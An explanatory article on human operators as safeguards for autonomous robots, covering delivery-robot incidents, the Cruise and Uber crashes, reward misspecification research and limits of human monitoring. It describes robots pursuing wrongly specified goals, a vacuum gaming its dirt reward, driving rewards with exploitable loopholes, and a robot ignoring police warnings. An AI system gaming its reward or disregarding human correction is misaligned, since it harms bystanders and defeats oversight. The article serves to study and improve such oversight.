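# Human Operators as Safeguards for Autonomous Robots with Misspecified Goals

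## What is a human operator supposed to prevent?

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, chooses its own actions and moves without a person steering each step. Examples include delivery robots, driverless taxis, and some warehouse carriers and drones. Makers usually assign a person, called an operator, to supervise the robot from beside it or from a distance and step in when something goes wrong. This arrangement, in which the robot chooses its actions and the operator can direct, correct or stop it, is called supervised autonomy. An intervention is any act by which the operator stops, blocks, corrects or takes over from the robot.

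In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue when she saw a food-delivery robot stopped on the curb ramp ahead of her. Starship Technologies' robots had roamed the campus over the summer, usually with a human handler several feet behind. By October the handlers had gone, she recalled on the site of NCDJ, a centre for journalism about disability. The robot stayed there while other pedestrians crossed, and the walk signal was ending as she reached the ramp. In an explanation on Twitter, reproduced by Food On Demand, she said the robot does not move until it senses a safe time to cross, so anyone who needs the ramp has to stay in traffic that has started moving again. She managed to get onto the curb. The university suspended the trial the same day, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of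 Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019).

Ackerman inferred the robot's rule from the outside, and the real software may have been more complicated. If she was right, nothing malfunctioned. The robot was waiting for a safe gap, but it waited on the ramp, where it put somebody else in danger. A handler walking behind it could have pulled it off the ramp. Someone in an office, watching moving and stationary robots on a screen, would have seen a robot waiting normally to cross the road.

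The idea of having a person supervise a semi-automatic machine is much older than the delivery robot. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, edited a volume on what he called supervisory control in 1976. His 1992 book on telerobotics strictly defined it as an arrangement in which one or more people program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer itself runs the control loop, reading the sensors and correcting the motion. This made it easier to control machines at a distance. A person who steers by delayed signals tends to overcorrect, but if the machine makes the fast corrections itself, delay only slows giving orders and checking results. Supervisory control also let engineers automate the parts of a task they understood and leave the rest to the supervisor. The supervisor's part is difficult because it consists largely of cases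 the engineers could not work out beforehand.

### Four jobs under one name

"Operator" covers at least four jobs, and a useful thing to ask about each is what happens if the person does nothing.

An operator in the loop must approve an action before it happens, so the robot does not act until the person says yes. An operator on the loop watches the robot act and may veto, and here silence lets the action through. Bonnie Docherty drew this line for Human Rights Watch in a 2012 report on autonomous weapons, with "out of the loop" for systems in which no human action plays a part. A distracted approver holds up the work, while a distracted watcher lets everything past. (An approver who says yes to every request does too, which makes the difference smaller in practice than on paper.)

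In remote assistance, a distant person gives a vehicle information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage. This is the definition in SAE J3016, the engineering standard for automated driving terms, as quoted in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026). The person might identify an object, interpret a traffic officer's gesture or authorise a manoeuvre that the vehicle has proposed. If no one answers, the vehicle waits or carries out its fallback, such as pulling over.

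In remote driving, a distant person brakes, steers and accelerates in real time. For other robots, this is usually called teleoperation. *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (Darvish, Penco and colleagues, 2023) describes the user as the person who both controls the robot and identifies the intended outcome. While a person is in control, the goal is largely their own, so a badly written objective in the software can do much less damage. Teleoperation requires one attentive person per robot and a good connection.

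Shi and colleagues classify a person's job by where their input enters the vehicle's processing, not by the equipment they use. Input to sensing or planning is assistance, and only input that goes straight to the controllers or actuators is driving. In their example, a vehicle has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, and a person at a steering wheel shows that they would drive straight over it. The software treats this as information about the shadow, and the vehicle goes on driving itself. The person has therefore only assisted, although an onlooker would say that they drove the car.

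A narrower category, which Wolf and others call remote intervention, covers telling a waiting vehicle to proceed, ordering a safe stop, switching the system off, and sounding the horn. These commands give the operator coarse control, but an operator whose role is to veto the vehicle's actions often needs only a stop order.

Shi and colleagues do not treat monitoring as a separate job, reasoning that people monitor well only when they know what they have to detect, identify or react to. They always make it part of another task. The vehicle may request help, or the human assistant may see a need that the vehicle has not registered, which requires someone to be watching. Monitoring matters most when the assistant sends a vehicle outside its operating domain, the places, speeds, weather and tasks for which it is approved to act on its own. If the assistant declares that a stretch of road that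 looks blocked is drivable, the vehicle may disregard an object that it had detected correctly. Shi and colleagues treat continuous monitoring as mandatory in that case, because the advice itself may have weakened the vehicle's ability to avoid a collision.

### Three ways to cause harm

On Ackerman's reading, the Pittsburgh robot carried out the wrong goal well. This is an example of goal misspecification, in which the objective, instruction or rule that a robot follows differs from what its makers or users want. Starship presumably wanted robots that cross roads without endangering anybody. "Wait at the ramp until it is safe for the robot" is close to that goal, and on most crossings the two would lead to the same visible behavior. Goals can be misspecified in many ways, from a careless instruction to a flaw in how training scores success.

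A collision in Tallinn in October 2026, by contrast, looks like a case of a right goal carried out badly. A Starship robot entered a crossing against a red light in the dark during the evening rush hour, and a city bus braked hard to avoid it. Rhein-Zeitung's *Mehrere Verletzte* (2026) gives the bus company's count of up to nine people hurt after standing passengers fell. Nobody at Starship wanted robots to cross on red, and the robot's rules evidently forbade it. El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* reports the possible causes listed by Pepe Aaviksoo, the company's head of operations. He said that a lit billboard stood behind the traffic lights, that the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from where the robot stood, and that its light sensor did not work properly. These were early explanations, given while the company was still investigating. Aaviksoo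 also said that the robots had passed that junction successfully more than 4,000 times, which is evidence that the rule was sound and helps explain why nobody was watching this crossing.

The remaining cause is an unforeseen condition, a situation that the designers did not plan or test for. On 15 June 2026, DoorDash's delivery robot Dot drove into an active police operation in Arizona. Geo News' *Robot refuses to leave active SWAT scene in Arizona* (2026) reports that it passed the perimeter and did not respond to officers who warned it to turn back. No operator was there, so the police had to contact DoorDash, which sent a technician to remove the robot. Its software may not have represented police cordons.

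These causes overlap. DoorDash's spokesperson defended the robot by saying that "Dot stopped and waited safely while authorities managed the scene." Stopping is a sensible fallback on an ordinary street but a poor one in the middle of an armed police operation, so the case could equally count as one of wrong goals. Nobody wanted the robot to follow the rule "when in doubt, stop" there. Separating the causes is still useful because some make the operator's job much easier than others.

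A robot that performs badly often hesitates, swerves, loses its position or asks for assistance, and software can turn each of these signs into an alert. An unforeseen condition sometimes produces similar signs, if the robot's sensors register that the scene is unusual. A robot that carries out a wrong goal well produces none of them, because they all reflect a gap between what the robot is trying to do and what it manages to do. The gap is instead between the robot's goal and what people want, and it is visible only in the world outside the robot, for example when a woman in a wheelchair is in the road.

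The usual definitions of the operator's work also assume that the robot's goal is correct. Under the SAE definition, remote assistance begins when a vehicle encounters a situation it cannot manage, but a vehicle with a wrong goal may have no difficulty pursuing it. Shi and colleagues write that the remote operator and the automation pursue a shared objective, with the person filling in where the machine's processing fails or is uncertain. That is a fair description of most of the work, but it assumes a shared objective, which is in doubt when the robot's goal is wrong. An operator whose checklist comes from the same specification as the robot's software will look for departures from that specification and find none. To catch the error, operators need their own idea of a good outcome and permission to act on it even when every indicator is normal.

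However, a wrong goal tends to cause the same error at every ramp and on every robot in the fleet, so an operator who misses it at first may notice the pattern later, and one correction can then protect everyone. An operator who misses a misread traffic light has no second chance to protect the passengers on that bus. But repetition helps only if reports reach someone who can change the rule. In Pittsburgh, the person in danger reported the problem on Twitter.

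### The five links of a catch

An operator can prevent a harm only if five things happen: the operator notices that something is wrong, understands what it is, decides on the right response and acts in time, and the robot obeys. The first four steps follow a standard account of human information processing, which Shi and colleagues take from Parasuraman and others (2000). In that account, a person senses something, becomes aware of it, makes a decision and carries out a response. The requirements that the operator act in time and that the robot obey are additions to that account.

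Operators did not notice the danger in time to prevent the Tallinn collision. ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety* reports that an office team can take control of a robot but does not watch the robots constantly. With several thousand robots around the world, Aaviksoo said, constant monitoring is "simply not physically possible or economically sustainable". The robot contacted the team only after the collision, when all the team could do was move it off the road.

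The aftermath shows that people can notice an incident and still misunderstand it. Aaviksoo said Starship's team thought the situation was clear because the bus had driven on and no police or rescue vehicles had appeared, but passengers had fallen. The mistake was easy to make because nobody on board had asked for an ambulance and the bus driver had agreed with his control centre to carry on. Estonian rules require a robot's operator to notify the emergency services if someone is hurt and the operator is able to recognise it, for example through a camera, so an injury outside the camera's view may go unreported.

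An operator with a clear view can still find it hard to decide what to do, because stopping is not always safe. A robot that stops halfway across a road may face and cause more danger than one that finishes crossing. Whether the operator can act in time depends on how long the hazard lasts. Dot sat still, so a technician could drive out to fetch it, but a bus a few metres away leaves only about as much time as a person needs to react.

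In the last link, the command has to cross a wireless network, and the vehicle may not carry it out as given. Shi and colleagues note that in remote assistance the vehicle's software can verify, replan or override what the person sends, and that even in remote driving an onboard controller may block steering that would lead to a collision. These checks protect the public from an operator's mistakes, but they could also prevent an operator from correcting the robot's mistakes unless the stop command bypasses the checks.

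The links multiply. Take some invented numbers, chosen only to show the arithmetic. An operator notices a developing harm 90% of the time, understands it and decides rightly in 80% of the cases noticed, acts in time in 80% of those, and the stop works 98% of the time:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.98 ≈ 0.56

None of these figures looks alarming alone, but together they let 44 harms in 100 through. By the same formula, a flawless stop button would raise the share of harms prevented from 0.56 to only about 0.58, while getting the operator to act in time in 95% of cases would raise it to 0.67.

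The multiplication is exact only if each number is measured on the cases that got through the link before it. People more often measure the links separately and multiply the averages, which gives the wrong answer because the links share causes. Suppose the same operator is alert for half the shift and tired for the other half. When alert, they notice everything and succeed at each of the next two links 95% of the time. When tired, the figures are 80%, 65% and 65%. The averages are still 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, but the operator now catches about 88% of harms when alert and 33% when tired, or 61% overall. That overall rate is slightly higher than before, but the tired half of the shift is much more dangerous than the average. Other connections pull the average down. Every second spent understanding a scene leaves less time to act, and a failing network can cut off the picture and the stop command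 together.

How often the operator prevents harm also depends on the cause of the harm, probably more than on tiredness. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the robot announces its fault, and the operator notices 99% of the time and judges correctly in 90% of those cases. With the other two links unchanged, the operator catches about 70% of these failures. If the robot is instead smoothly pursuing the wrong goal, the same operator might notice 30% of the time and judge correctly in half of those cases, and so catch only about 12%. A company that tested its operators only on announced faults would measure the 70% rate but not the 12% rate.

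## How does a robot come to pursue the wrong goal?

Suppose a company builds a robot vacuum and gives it the goal of sucking up as much dirt as possible. The vacuum can score higher by dumping out the dirt it has collected and sucking it up again than by cleaning the floor once. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist who studies how people specify goals for machines, gives this example in AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an interview for a research fellowship programme. He says such a vacuum is in many cases worse than no vacuum at all. His minimum standard of safety is that even a robot with a badly specified goal should leave people no worse off than they would be without it.

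The company wanted a clean floor, but it rewarded the robot for the amount of dirt it collected, which is easier to measure. Collecting more dirt usually makes the floor cleaner, so the mistake is easy to miss. This kind of formula, called a reward function, scores outcomes, and engineers build or train a robot to maximise the score. Makers can also set a goal through examples of good behaviour, an instruction in ordinary language, or a fixed rule for emergencies, and the goal can go wrong in each case.

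### A feature with no weight

A simple reward function is a weighted sum. The designer chooses features of a route that the software can measure and gives each one a weight:

score = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

The designer of a hypothetical delivery robot cares about speed and protecting lawns. The robot loses 1 point for every metre it travels and 2 more for every metre on grass. It can take three routes to a customer.

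| Route | Length | Metres on grass | Metres within arm's reach of people | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the school gate | 60 m | 0 | 15 | −60 |
| Round the block | 80 m | 0 | 0 | −80 |
| Across the lawn | 50 m | 20 | 0 | −90 |

The robot goes past the school gate and squeezes through a crowd of children because the fourth column has no weight in its score. Its cameras may detect every child, which lets it avoid hitting them, but the score gives it no reason to keep its distance.

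If the designer remembers the children and takes off 1 point for each metre close to people, the school route scores −75, which is still higher than the detour. The robot takes the detour only if the penalty is more than about 1.33 points per metre. So the designer has to think of the feature and also set its penalty correctly. Testing may not reveal a mistake in either. If the designer tested the robot on an empty campus during the holidays, it would take the same routes whatever the penalty for passing close to people.

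### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed a way for a robot to allow for this kind of omission. The robot treats the reward function it has received as evidence about what the designer wants, and interprets that evidence in light of where the designer tested it. Their main assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that lead to truly good behaviour in the test environment. In symbols:

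P(stated weights | true weights, test environment) ∝ exp(β × true weights · φ)

Here φ is the list of average feature totals that the robot collects in the test environment when it follows the stated weights. The dot means multiplying each true weight by its feature total and adding the results. β sets how good the robot assumes its designer is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of true weights, given the stated weights. This takes a lot of computation because it requires working out how the robot would have behaved under every other reward the designer might have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations.

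On the empty campus, the total for "metres close to people" is zero whatever the robot does, so the true weight for people drops out of the formula and the test gives no information about it. If the robot starts out treating penalties of 0, 1 and 2 points per metre as equally likely, they are still equally likely after the calculation. But the campus had lawns, and the stated reward kept the robot off them, so it becomes more likely that the designer minds the robot driving on grass.

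The robot then has to choose a route without knowing the right penalty. If it uses the average penalty, 1 point, it still goes past the school. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot score each option under the worst weights that remain plausible. Here the worst plausible penalty is 2 points, which gives the school route −90 and the detour −80, so the robot takes the detour.

They tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid. The designer writes a reward for a map of dirt and grass, and the robot moves to maps where 5% of the squares are lava. A robot that took the reward literally often drove onto the lava, while one that used the new method largely avoided it. This held even when the software had no label for lava and received only 50 raw readings for each square. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted the ground into dirt, grass and target. The classifier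 could mistake a lava square for the target, which misled the literal robot. The new method had to infer the reward from routes planned on the classifier's labels. Those labels are not a simple weighted sum of the raw readings, so it was harder to infer both a suitable reward and how uncertain that reward was.

Lavaland is much simpler than a real street. The method also needs something close to the true reward among the candidates it considers. Because the robot plans for the worst, it avoids unfamiliar things that are good as well as those that are dangerous. It would avoid a pot of gold that was missing from the test map as much as it would avoid lava. *Inverse Reward Design* ends by suggesting that the robot use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on the method, describes the designer as knowing the true reward implicitly,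 and people can often answer a question about a case they would never have thought to write down.

The method also assumes that the robot behaved roughly as the designer wanted in the tests. If the stated reward produced bad behaviour there and nobody noticed, the robot will treat that behaviour as approved.

### What published driving rewards accept

Researchers who train driving software often use reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions and adjusts its policy, the mapping from what it senses to what it does, to collect more reward. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined 19 publications of this kind and developed eight checks for their reward functions. Failing any of the first four means that the reward is faulty:

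- it pays for a way of driving instead of measuring results
- it ranks two trips in the opposite order from people
- it accepts too much risk
- it contains a loophole that training can exploit

The other four checks give warnings about missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice, rewards tuned by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions of the problem.

Knox and colleagues checked how the reward functions rank trips by comparing a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. They had enough detail to calculate scores for nine of the functions, and seven of those scored the crash higher.

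The risk check extends this comparison. Say that a reward function gives 0 for staying parked, 100 for completing a 10 km trip and −400 for crashing halfway. Knox and colleagues look for the probability of arriving, p, at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

0 = 100p − 400(1 − p)

This gives a break-even point of p = 0.8, or four completed trips for every crash. Counting the half trip that ends in the crash, the car covers 45 km per crash. A policy that crashed slightly less often would score better than leaving the car parked. To move the break-even point to one crash per 500,000 km, the designer would have to raise the crash penalty from 400 points to about 5 million.

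None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have accepted a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as that teenager. One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, so it is unfair to judge it by real-road standards. A low crash penalty can also be deliberate, because a beginner policy may learn never to move if the penalty is huge. Knox and colleagues answer that researchers could start with a more competent policy, or keep the true penalty fixed and phase it in during training.

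Thirteen of the 19 publications clearly rewarded a way of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Designing the reward by trial and error was even more common. Researchers from eight of the publications described their design process to Knox and colleagues, and all eight had adjusted the reward until the trained policy looked satisfactory. Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes in the driving literature and suspect that this tuning had removed them. Tuning removes faults that show up in the test setting, so those left for an operator to catch are more likely to appear only in other settings.

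The problem persisted three years later. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sorts driving rewards into safety, comfort, progress and traffic rules. It finds that researchers often formulate these categories inadequately and without common standards, and that some rewards ignore the driving context. Both reviews cover published research, so we can't tell from them how often the same faults occur in commercial robotaxis.

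### Goals taught by example or in words

A designer who cannot write down a good reward may be able to demonstrate good behaviour instead. In inverse reinforcement learning, software uses an expert's behaviour to infer the reward that the expert seems to be maximising. In other methods, people choose which of two examples they prefer. *LORD* (2024), a paper on reward design for driving, calls these approaches impractical for many real uses because they need many examples or a lot of human effort.

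Examples can also leave things out. If the expert drives only on an empty campus, the recordings contain nothing about keeping away from people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' approximation relies on this similarity between rewards and demonstrations, since it treats the stated reward as if it were a batch of demonstrations in the test environment. Demonstrations also include the demonstrators' habits, so a policy trained to copy drivers who roll through stop signs may learn to do the same. If the software copies actions without inferring a reward, engineers have no formula to inspect and must find the mistake in the robot's behaviour.

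Ordinary language leaves out even more. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and did not think to exclude his food and his family. People usually fill such gaps. Someone asked to leave a parcel by the door will not put it where a wheelchair user can't get past. A robot given the same instruction needs software that fills in the unspoken condition, and if the software fills in the wrong one, the robot can follow the instruction exactly and still block the door.

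### The Cruise crash

Engineers also write fixed rules for what a robot should do when something goes wrong. On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, followed such a rule in San Francisco while a woman was trapped beneath it.

Much of what the public knows comes from a report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a root-cause analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise (2024) filed both with the California Public Utilities Commission. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients were Cruise and GM. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merges the two documents' timelines and advises readers to assume that both present events as favourably as possible for Cruise. The times below count from the moment the robotaxi hit the woman.

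| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk against the signal. The robotaxi is moving at about 5.5 mph. |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi has sped up to about 13.5 mph. |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way, and she stops in the next lane. |
| −2.9 | A Nissan with a human driver hits her at 21.7 mph without braking first. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
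| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel then runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her along. |
| Within 5 | Remote assistance staff in Arizona connect to the robotaxi. |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop. |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet. |

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault in the robotaxi that could have contributed to the crash. The robotaxi's response to a collision depended partly on where the impact was. Just before the impact, the laser sensors that the collision software relied on could detect only the woman's raised leg, so the software recorded a hit on the side of the car. A frontal hit would have led to an emergency stop, but for this side impact the rule was to move to the outermost lane and stop there. The robotaxi was already in that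 lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the software did not treat the spot as a place to stop.

These perception errors contributed to the crash, but the rule was also flawed. When choosing a response, the software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian, so labelling the woman correctly would not have kept the car still. The rule did not require the software to establish where she was before moving the car. In the terms of the delivery robot example, her position was a feature with no weight. Koopman suspects that public anger at stranded robotaxis blocking traffic led Cruise to favour clearing the lane.

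According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, a filing with the US vehicle-safety regulator, Cruise had designed the manoeuvre to minimise safety risks "and other disruption" after a collision. Cruise's description of the defect, quoted in NHTSA's investigation summary, is close to a definition of goal misspecification: the car might try to pull over when that was not the desired response.

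The software had a similar gap in the seconds before the impact. It checked whether the woman or the Nissan would cross the robotaxi's path, but not whether they would hit each other, although the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. Exponent's summary suggests that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. That seems to conflict with Exponent's calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before contact, as she landed in the lane, would have avoided her completely. The robotaxi sent its first braking command about half a second too late.

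Nobody was in the car or watching it continuously. Its first stop lasted about a twentieth of a second, so no remote operator could have prevented the pullover. The Arizona staff then connected with slightly delayed video and sound. One saw the woman thrown onto the hood and heard the bumps. Another saw the car already pulling over.

Exponent assumes that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. If an operator connected 5 seconds after the impact and took that long to react, a stop command would have gone out 7 or 8 seconds after the impact, when the car had already begun to slow down on its own. A faster connection might have shortened the dragging a little. Without the wheel slip, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet, which takes about 9 seconds at its top dragging speed of 7.7 mph. In that case, an operator could have cut the distance substantially.

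Someone in the driver's seat would have had a much better chance of preventing the dragging. Koopman argues that a safety driver could have done so and might have slowed the car before the first impact. Exponent concludes that an alert driver would have noticed the collision and checked before driving on. The remote staff could also have prevented the dragging if the rule had kept the car still until one of them authorised it to move, because they were connected within seconds and could see and hear that a person had been hit.

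The people who could change the rule were slow to learn what the remote team had seen. Cruise first classed the crash as minor, relying on the remote team's description. An engineer worked out from the remote assistance data that the car had dragged the woman, and told colleagues at 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash. That afternoon the engineering and safety teams asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive and the chief operating officer decided against it, and the chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case". California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. On 7 November the company recalled the software in all 950 of its cars, and GM said in a filing that the updated version would keep the cars still in similar cases (Krisher, 2023, *GM's Cruise self-driving unit is recalling all its cars to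 update software*).

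## Can a person watching a robot act in time?

Nobody was continuously watching the Cruise robotaxi when it hit the woman in San Francisco, and it was already dragging her when the remote staff connected. A company can remove that delay by having someone watch constantly, from the driver's seat or a few steps behind the robot. Even then, the robot keeps moving while the person reacts and while it brakes.

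### The time budget

Take a car travelling at 40 mph, or 17.9 metres per second. A hazard appears, and the operator needs 2.5 seconds to notice it, realise that the car is not going to deal with it, and press the brake. (This is the middle of the range that Exponent used in its analysis of the Cruise crash.) The car then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking. The distance it needs is:

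17.9 × 2.5 + 17.9² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 45 m + 23 m = 68 m

At 40 mph a car covers 68 m in 3.8 seconds, so the operator has to start responding at least 3.8 seconds before the car would reach the hazard. The car travels two-thirds of that distance before the brakes take effect.

The same sum works for other machines. The speeds and braking rates for the delivery robot and the robot arm below are only illustrative.

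| Machine | Speed | Distance during response | Distance while stopping | Warning needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot | 1.7 m/s | 4.3 m | 0.7 m | 2.9 s |
| Car at 25 mph | 11.2 m/s | 28 m | 9 m | 3.3 s |
| Car at 40 mph | 17.9 m/s | 45 m | 23 m | 3.8 s |
| Robot arm | 2 m/s | 5 m | 0.2 m | 2.6 s |

The delivery robot needs nearly as many seconds of warning as the car, but it travels only 5 m in that time. A handler walking behind it can usually see further than that, and most pedestrians can step aside. The main danger to people near a slow robot often comes from something faster. A bus at 30 mph covers about 34 m while the handler is still responding, so the handler has to look well beyond the robot to keep it out of the bus's way.

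At 2 metres per second, the arm would have to start 5 metres away to give a person time to respond. A worker beside it may be half a metre away, which the arm covers in a quarter of a second, so an operator with a finger on the stop button can't stop a bad movement partway through. The operator can still refuse a movement before it starts, or notice that the last few came too close to somebody and stop the arm before the next one.

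An operator also takes longer to brake than a driver, because an operator who sees a pedestrian must first judge whether the car is about to brake by itself. Suppose the car normally begins to slow 60 m from a pedestrian, and the operator waits until that point before concluding that something is wrong. After 2.5 seconds only 15 m are left, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 23 mph. An operator who intervenes earlier will often interrupt a car that was going to stop anyway, and a company that wants long uninterrupted test drives may discourage early intervention.

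In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about automatically controlled industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge divided failures by how fast they develop. Operators can shut a plant down by hand if the process can safely be left alone for several minutes while they work out what is happening. For somewhat faster failures, heavily practised responses can give them more time. If a failure takes only a few seconds and gives no earlier sign, the response has to be automatic. Bainbridge thought that nobody should build the plant if engineers can't provide a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

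By that standard, a robot arm working next to people needs an automatic stop. The car is harder to classify. Many road hazards develop over five or ten seconds, and an operator who has followed the scene can use that time, but one who looks up at the last moment has as little time to react as in a failure without warning.

### Why watching gets worse

The 2.5-second figure also depends on the operator looking at the road and understanding what is happening on it. Bainbridge gave several reasons why people who supervise automatic systems often don't do this.

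The first is vigilance, the ability to keep paying attention while waiting for a rare event. Citing experiments Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep a useful watch on a display that hardly ever changes for more than about 30 minutes. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the watching, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm stops working. Some plants tried to keep operators attentive by making them write down readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

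The half-hour limit may not carry over exactly to self-driving cars, because a street is busier than a control panel. But the operator is watching for the car's mistakes, and a good system may go weeks without making one.

Operators also need situation awareness, which means knowing what is nearby, what it is doing and what it will probably do next. Bainbridge described plant operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In her account, the knowledge they kept in mind was mostly predictions and decisions they had already worked out, which take time to build up. Someone who has to take over quickly acts on very little of this knowledge. An operator who has been watching the road may know that a person at the kerb has been walking steadily towards the car's lane for three seconds, but one who has just looked up from a screen sees the person without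 knowing how they have been moving.

Operators also lose skill without practice. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argued that a skilled person who only monitors gradually becomes a beginner again. Because operators take over when something has already gone wrong, they need more skill than usual when they have less of it. The first operators of an automated plant can still draw on what they learned by running it manually, but their successors never had that chance. Bainbridge suggested that the most reliable systems may therefore need the most operator training.

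Bainbridge blamed these difficulties on engineers automating what they could and leaving the rest to operators. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. For example, a robot that steers against a dragging wheel may keep a straight line until the drag is too strong to correct, then suddenly veer.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on earlier studies, and parts of it apply to robots better than others. Loss of manual skill matters a great deal if the operator must drive a robot out of trouble. It matters less if they only have to press a stop button, although they still have to be watching.

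### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was in the driver's seat. The final report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

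| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she has put her phone. |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 107 m ahead. The software classes her as a vehicle outside the car's path. The car is moving at 44 mph. |
| 5.2 | The laser sensors detect her, and the software now classes her as an unknown object that is standing still. |
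| 3.9 | The car comes out of a bend, about 74 m from the point of impact. The software predicts that a vehicle will carry on along the next lane. |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object. |
| 2.6 | The software classes her as a bicycle standing still, then as one travelling along the next lane. |
| 1.5 | It classes her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round her. |
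| 1.2 | It classes her as a bicycle fully in the car's path. This counts as an emergency, and the software holds back braking for one second. |
| About 1 | The operator looks up. |
| 0.2 | The second ends. An alert sounds, and the software begins a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel, which switches off the automation. |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph. |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

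The car's sensors detected Herzberg early enough. But whenever the software changed its classification of an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. As Herzberg crossed the road at walking pace, the software repeatedly treated her as an object that had just appeared. It also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

Uber knew that people jaywalked. Its operator training used motorised dummies on a closed course to prepare trainees for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they met them on test drives. The software did not account for jaywalkers, and the company left them to the operator, which is the division of work that Bainbridge described.

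Uber also relied on the operator when it decided to hold back braking. It defined an emergency as a hazard that the car could avoid only by braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or by increasing its braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the software detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second. The delay gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over. Uber introduced the delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently.

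During that second the software gave the operator no alert. Afterwards, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

The NTSB accepted that a short delay may be reasonable in an experimental system that produces false alarms, but found that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable had made testing on public roads more dangerous. Removing the delay would not have been enough on its own, because the system also limited how fast braking could increase. At the limit of 5 metres per second cubed, a car takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared, and Herzberg was by then 1.2 seconds away. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, let the car brake to reduce the force of a collision, and raised the limit to 20 metres per second cubed,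 which lets the car reach full braking in about a third of a second.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path with its system switched on. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. The car missed her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also found that the standard car either missed a dummy pushing a bicycle or hit it much more slowly.

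In the simulations where the car missed Herzberg, it arrived later, which gave her time to walk clear. The 68 m is the distance needed for a complete stop, so an operator who brakes too late to stop may still save someone's life.

### Where the operator was looking

Phone records show that the operator was streaming a television show throughout the drive. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the car's tablet, which showed the route and let her log unusual events, but the tablet's data show that she had not. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down at the console. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and the final glance lasted about 5 seconds. A car at 40 mph covers nearly 90 m in that time, which is more than the total distance allowed for noticing a hazard and stopping.

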